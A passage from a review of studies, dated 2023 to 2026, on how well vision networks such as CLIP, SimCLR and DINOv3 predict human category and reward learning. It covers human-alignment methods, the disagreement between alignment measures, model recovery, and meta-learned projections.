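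CLIP predicts human choices better than SimCLR, even though SimCLR has higher class separation, higher CKA and lower dimensionality, all of which went with better predictions across all the networks. These three properties therefore don't explain CLIP's advantage, and there is no good reason to expect that raising class separation, for example, would make a network's choices more human-like. Of the measures in the table, only task accuracy ranks the three objectives in the same order as how well they predict human choices, and the differences in accuracy are small.

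The comparison also casts doubt on whether larger networks predict human choices better. In reward learning, the large network's predictions were worse than the base network's under all three objectives. For CLIP, R² was .096 with the base network and .072 with the large one.

The training objective explains only a small part of the original CLIP's lead. CLIP-ViT-L/14 scores .06 higher than the large SimCLR network in category learning and .10 higher in reward learning. Switching from the SimCLR objective to the CLIP objective on the same images closes less than a quarter of either gap, and using both objectives closes about 40 percent. The rest must come from the much larger training set or other differences in training.

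Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Demircan and colleagues point out that an image with a caption may carry more information than two altered copies of the image. A caption such as "my grandmother's butter dish" indicates what the object is for, which cropping and recolouring the image would not reveal. A fairer control would give a network the same extra information in a form other than language, such as a list of numerical ratings for each picture. Demircan and colleagues also could not test how well networks trained only on labels would do with enough data. The obvious networks to test are those trained on a private collection of about three billion labelled images, which beat CLIP at predicting similarity judgements in the study by Muttenthaler and colleagues.

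### The language question since then

Captions probably make networks somewhat more human-like, but other studies suggest that the benefit depends on what researchers measure. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, had already used Mu's networks to predict two kinds of human data. With images and architecture held constant, captions did not improve predictions of activity in the visual cortex, but they clearly improved predictions of how people rated their emotional response to pictures. People also make judgements in the learning tasks, so the benefit of captions there fits this pattern.

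In *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), researchers trained CLIP and the self-supervised method DINO from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and training schedule. Captions helped most in telling similar categories apart, while the amount of data mattered more for general classification. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar split when networks are compared with human similarity judgements. CLIP best matched how humans arrange individual objects, while self-supervised networks failed at that level but captured some broad categories. The hidden rules in the learning tasks concern broad properties, such as being an animal or food, so results from those tasks may understate how much captions help with finer distinctions.

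Other results are weaker evidence for language than they first appear. In *Language modulates vision* (2025), CLIP best matched human judgements of how related objects are, followed by a network trained on labels and then a self-supervised network. The researchers attribute this to language, but CLIP was also trained on far more images. In *Modeling typicality in human action perception with CLIP representations*, Durovic, Mur and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly people judged whether a word such as "biking" matched a picture. The original CLIP predicted the response times well. A smaller CLIP and a SimCLR network, both trained on the same 15 million images, also predicted them, but less well. Training with captions was therefore not enough to match the original CLIP, and SimCLR, which was trained without captions, still captured part of the pattern.

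Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, report that large language models accurately predict visual brain responses in non-human primates as well as in people. Monkeys have no language, so a match between a language-trained network and a brain can come from something other than language, such as regularities in the world that text and vision both reflect.

Mehta and Bonner (2026) provide the strongest evidence that networks need neither captions nor huge datasets, in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*. They ran ImageNet photographs through an existing network and split the photographs at the median along the main directions in which the network's representations varied. Three such splits give eight classes. They then trained networks from scratch to predict only the class of each photograph, which supplies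 at most three bits of information per image.

With as few as eight classes, these networks matched human similarity judgements on THINGS better than every other network tested, including CLIP and the self-supervised DINOv3. The classes had to be meaningful, since networks trained on splits based on raw pixels matched brain activity only weakly. Some of the classes came from CLIP's representations, so the networks could have picked up what CLIP had learned from captions. But Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with classes from AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet labels, and with classes they defined by hand.

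However, their results concern similarity judgements, and learning a rule may require details that training on eight classes discards. Testing these networks on the category and reward learning tasks would show whether such coarse training is also enough for human-like learning.

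## 2024 to 2026: does human-likeness carry over from one task to another?

In their 2024 paper, Demircan and colleagues tested networks that other groups had made more human-like using three methods, each of which trained networks on a different kind of human data. If human-likeness were a single property, these human-aligned networks should also be better at predicting how people learn.

### Three ways to make a network more human-like

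Harmonization trains a network to rely on the parts of an image that people use to recognise objects. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from ClickMe, a game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object. Combining many players' marks gives a human map for each of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. The network's map shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect its output. Training reduces both classification errors and the mismatch between the two maps. In one vision transformer, the match with the human maps rose from 29 to 73 percent of the match between people.

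In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) trained networks on people's similarity judgements about synthetic images. They generated 100,000 sets of three images and asked people which of two was more like the third. After keeping only the 20,019 sets on which at least six people had voted and all had agreed, they adjusted under 1 percent of the parameters of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO. The combined networks matched the human answer 96 percent of the time.

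gLocal learns from the 4.7 million odd-one-out choices on THINGS. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, left the network itself alone and fitted a linear transformation W to its output. A transformation fitted only to the human choices scrambled the fine detail: for just 12 percent of ImageNet test images did the closest other image stay the closest. They therefore minimised

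(1 − α) · (error on human choices) + α · (change in each image's neighbourhood) + λ · (distance of W from a plain rescaling)

With the added terms, 76 percent of images kept their closest neighbour.

A linear transformation gives the learner in the Schulz group's tasks no new information. The learner's estimate is a weighted sum of a network's numbers, and a weighted sum of the transformed numbers is also a weighted sum of the original ones. But the transformation changes which rules are easier to learn, because the learner is penalized according to the sum of its squared weights. Suppose metal objects differ from others by only 0.1 on some number. To separate them by 1, the learner needs a weight of 10, which adds 100 to that sum. If the transformation stretches the number tenfold, a weight of 1 is enough and adds only 1.

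Demircan and colleagues compared each human-aligned network with a baseline that had the same architecture and the same pretraining data.

| Method | Prediction of human choices | Average task accuracy | Class separation | CKA with the task embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization | Better for some networks | Higher | Lower for all | Lower |
| DreamSim | Worse | No gain | Lower for all | Lower |
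| gLocal | Better for some networks | Higher | Higher for all | Higher for most |

No method consistently improved the prediction of human choices. DreamSim's failure is unsurprising because all three pictures in each of its sets come from the same prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by one category, so the judgements concern features such as pose, colour and layout. They contain almost no information about what separates animals from tools, the kind of distinction the hidden rules depend on.

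The gLocal result is more surprising because gLocal was trained on the same kind of choices that the hidden rules came from. Demircan and colleagues note that this overlap makes it hard to tell how well gLocal would generalise to other settings. But the overlap should help gLocal, so its failure to consistently improve predictions is more informative than its occasional successes. The gain in task accuracy did not guarantee a better match with people, since people make mistakes.

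Later work is more favourable to training on THINGS. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a large network to the odd-one-out choices, used it to simulate human judgements on ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks on those judgements. On new triplets of images from three broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with most people on 36 to 57 percent, and the retrained ones on 66 to 69 percent. The retrained networks' uncertainty also tracked how long people took to answer, which the original networks' uncertainty hardly did.

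The retrained networks also learned better from few examples. Given one labelled image per class, they classified new images more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. So human-likeness learned from one similarity test can carry over to others and make a representation easier to learn from. However, none of these tests compares a network's choices with those of people learning a rule, and in 2024 the benefit was unreliable in that comparison.

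### How far the measures agree

Demircan and colleagues also asked whether networks that are good at predicting human learning score highly on existing measures of alignment. The table gives the rank correlations across networks.

| Other measure | Correlation with the learning score |
|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, original representations | .54 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices, after a fitted linear transformation | .61 |
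| Similarity ratings of animals, fruit and vegetables | .35 |
| DreamSim's judgements on synthetic images | No correlation |
| ClickMe maps (supervised networks only) | −.48 |

The two highest correlations are with the odd-one-out test, from which the hidden rules came. Even there, a correlation of .61 means one ranking accounts for only about 37 percent of the variance in the other. The correlation falls to .35 for ratings that Peterson and others collected independently, and disappears for DreamSim's finer visual comparisons.

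Demircan and colleagues suggest that matching people pixel by pixel may conflict with matching them on meaning, which would explain the negative correlation with ClickMe. But the correlation could also have arisen without such a conflict. Fel and colleagues had found that among 84 networks, the more accurate recent ones matched the human maps less well. If accurate networks also predict learning better, the two scores will move in opposite directions. The harmonized networks may also have contributed, since they are trained to match the ClickMe maps and several ranked near the bottom in 2023. Harmonization also improved learning predictions for some networks, which would be odd if the two goals were incompatible.

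Alignment measures often agree only weakly with one another. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared 80 networks on 69 measures of similarity to human or monkey vision and found an average correlation between measures of .198. In a smaller comparison of 42 networks, the match with ClickMe-style maps did not correlate significantly with any other measure. They conclude that alignment has many dimensions, assuming all the measures are sound. Some of the disagreement could be noise, because two unreliable measures of the same thing also correlate weakly.

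Noise would not easily produce a correlation of −.48, though, and the different kinds of alignment also have different consequences. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) treats visual strategies, coarse similarity and fine similarity as separate kinds of alignment. Networks that matched people on coarse similarity were also easier for people to interpret, while a match on fine similarity made no clear difference. Calling a network "human-aligned" without naming the task is therefore a mistake. CLIP's lead was in tasks that involved learning broad properties of objects, and a network could do well on those and still judge the similarity of two photographs of the same dog quite differently from a person.

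### Is the best-fitting network the right one?

Even within a single task, the network that predicts people best may not be the one that represents things most as they do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with model recovery, a check that simulates data from a known model and asks if the analysis picks that model out as the best. They used 20 vision networks and the THINGS odd-one-out task:

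1. Fit a linear transformation of each network's representation to 4.5 million human choices.
2. Adjust the randomness of its answers so that they vary as much as people's do.
3. Pick one network and have it generate synthetic choices on new triplets.
4. Fit all 20 networks to the synthetic choices from scratch, and test them on images left out of the fitting.
5. See whether the network that generated the choices predicts them best.

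With a few thousand triplets, the analysis identified the right network in under 20 percent of simulations, compared with 5 percent for guessing. With 100,000 triplets, which is typical of smaller experiments, it was right in under 50 percent of simulations, and with 4.2 million, in under 80 percent. In a larger set of 30 networks, the network it chose had the same broad type of training objective as the true source less than three quarters of the time.

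The networks are hard to tell apart mainly because the fitted transformation pulls them towards the same human-like arrangement of objects. Before fitting, the 20 networks agreed with people on 37 to 54 percent of triplets, and afterwards on 51 to 60 percent. Reducing every network to 500 features did not make them easier to tell apart, so the problem isn't just that some networks have more weights to adjust. The errors were also systematic, with the analysis repeatedly attributing another network's choices to a CLIP network, OpenAI's ResNet-50 version.

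That last result is a concern for a study in which CLIP ranked first, but the recovery rates do not apply directly. The Schulz group fitted only a slope to human choices, not the learner's weights. This is much closer to the rigid kind of comparison, in which Avitan and Golan could identify the source more reliably but predictions were less accurate.

A milder version of the problem remains because fitting every learner to the same outcomes pulls them all towards the correct answers. Learners with quite different representations will therefore agree on most trials. Only the remaining trials can distinguish them, and there are not many of these because the two tasks together have fewer than 16,000 choices. Demircan and colleagues do not report a model recovery analysis.

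Some of their comparisons are more reliable than others. In category learning, CLIP-ViT-L/14 leads the supervised ResNet-50 by about 500 points of log-likelihood, a gap far too large to be explained by a few odd choices. But CLIP-RN50x4 and the supervised ViT-H/14 have the same R², although the first was trained on captions and the second on labels, so we can't tell from people's choices which of the two is closer to the human representation.

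A large lead for CLIP could also reflect a bias rather than sampling error. A learner using CLIP may assign such well-judged probabilities that it would predict almost any sensible learner's choices well. Model recovery could test this by simulating participants whose choices come from the ResNet-50 learner, with a human amount of randomness, and checking whether ResNet-50 then predicts those choices better than CLIP. The code and the human choices are public, so this needs no new experiment.

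### 2026: training networks to learn new rules

Human-aligned networks are trained on people's answers, so they cannot explain how people came to represent things as they do. In June 2026, Demircan and colleagues tested an explanation in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*. They suggest that the constant need to learn new rules from a few examples shapes how people represent what they see. Meta-learning puts a network under similar pressure by training it on many small tasks so that it learns to pick up new ones.

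They needed thousands of meaningful rules, which they took from a CLIP network using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites the first network's numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any image (here, 64). Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as fabric items or small animals. Each feature became a task in which an image was a positive example if the feature was active for it, and the strength of the activation served as a graded outcome. This gave 7,251 training tasks on about 118,000 photographs, none of which appeared in the later comparisons with people.

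In each round of training, the computer picks one of thousands of tasks and draws 120 images, about half of them positive. A small Transformer, a network that processes sequences, receives the images one at a time, each with the outcome of the previous image. It has to predict whether each image is positive and how strongly. The input doesn't identify the task, so the network must infer it from the outcomes.

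An existing image network, the encoder, turns each image into a representation, which passes through a linear projection to the Transformer. Training adjusts the projection and the Transformer but not the encoder, and it uses no human data. After training, Demircan and colleagues discarded the Transformer and kept the projection. They then compared how well the encoder's original representations and the projected ones predicted people's choices in both 2023 experiments, using the same kinds of simple learner as before.

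For each comparison, they report a protected exceedance probability, which is the probability that the projected representation describes the majority of participants better, allowing for the possibility that the two representations do not differ. A value near .5 means that the data favour neither. A high value indicates confidence that the projected representation is better, but does not show how much better it is.

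| Encoder | Training | Category learning | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | Images and text | .94 | .55 |
| CLIP | Images and text | above .99 | .51 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | above .99 | at least .99 |
| MAE | Images only, by filling in hidden parts | above .99 | at least .99 |

The projection improved predictions of category learning and of the THINGS odd-one-out choices for all four encoders, though the category-learning evidence is a little weaker for SigLIP2. In reward learning, it helped only the two encoders trained without text. The benefit therefore carried over between similarity judgements and learning more reliably than it had for the human-aligned networks of 2024, although the two studies used different baselines.

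The category task closely resembles the training. In both, images appear one at a time with feedback, in sequences of 120, and about half are positive. The reward task shows two images at once and has no positive or negative class, so it is a harder test of whether the benefit generalises.

The projection is linear, so, like gLocal, it cannot have added information about the photographs. DINOv3 and MAE must already have contained the information the learner needed, but in a form that was hard to use. A low score in the 2024 ranking may therefore mean that a network represents the properties people attend to but gives them too little weight.

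The R² values in the two papers are not comparable because the methods differ. The 2026 study fits a "temperature" for each participant, which sets how random that person's choices are, whereas the earlier study estimates everyone's slope in one regression. The 2026 study also chooses the learner's penalty differently. These differences don't affect comparisons within each paper.

### Learning to learn, or learning from CLIP?

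The training tasks use concepts taken from CLIP, as Demircan and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP was already the best predictor of human choices in these experiments, so the projection may transfer some of its advantage to other encoders. The reward results are consistent with this explanation, since the two encoders that improved were the ones never trained on text.

A control experiment addresses part of the objection. Demircan and colleagues trained a second projection on the same CLIP-derived tasks, but gave each task its own output, so the model did not have to infer which task it was doing. This multitask model had the same information about which images belong to which concept as the meta-learned version, but did worse in most comparisons with human behaviour. This suggests that having to infer the task matters, beyond exposure to CLIP's concepts.

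The control is less convincing for reward learning, where the multitask model was competitive for MAE and SigLIP2. Only DINOv3's meta-learned version clearly beat both the original encoder and the multitask control. The CLIP encoder itself improved in category learning and on the odd-one-out task, which simple transfer from CLIP would not explain.

Brain scans also provide some evidence for learning to learn. Demircan and colleagues used existing recordings from three people who had each viewed 8,740 THINGS images over 12 sessions. The projected representations predicted brain activity better than the originals in all seven higher visual regions tested, which respond to faces, bodies, objects or scenes. They also outperformed the multitask model in each region, for all four encoders. Neither the original nor the projected representations were useful for predicting activity in the early visual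 areas.

These people were looking at pictures, not learning a rule, so the scans cannot show that the brain uses such a representation to learn. The significance tests show that the improvement is reliable within these three people, but give little evidence of how common it is in others. The analysis also fits weights to the brain data, and Avitan and Golan warn about this kind of flexibility in predicting behaviour. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different vision networks effectively tie for the best match to most visual regions, and *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that even untrained networks can predict brain activity about as accurately as trained ones. Better prediction of brain activity is therefore weak evidence that a representation is organised like the brain's.

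Demircan and colleagues also varied the training tasks. Models trained on tasks based on CLIP's raw numbers, or on simpler features such as textures from an earlier layer, mostly predicted behaviour less well. The researchers conclude that the tasks must involve separate, high-level concepts. But these alternatives provided far fewer tasks (768 and 499, compared with 7,251), so variety may explain some of the difference.

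All three sets of tasks came from the same CLIP network. The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that learning to learn adds something beyond exposure to CLIP's concepts, but they give no evidence that it would work without those concepts. Repeating the training with features from DINOv3, or with categories defined by people, would test directly whether it would.
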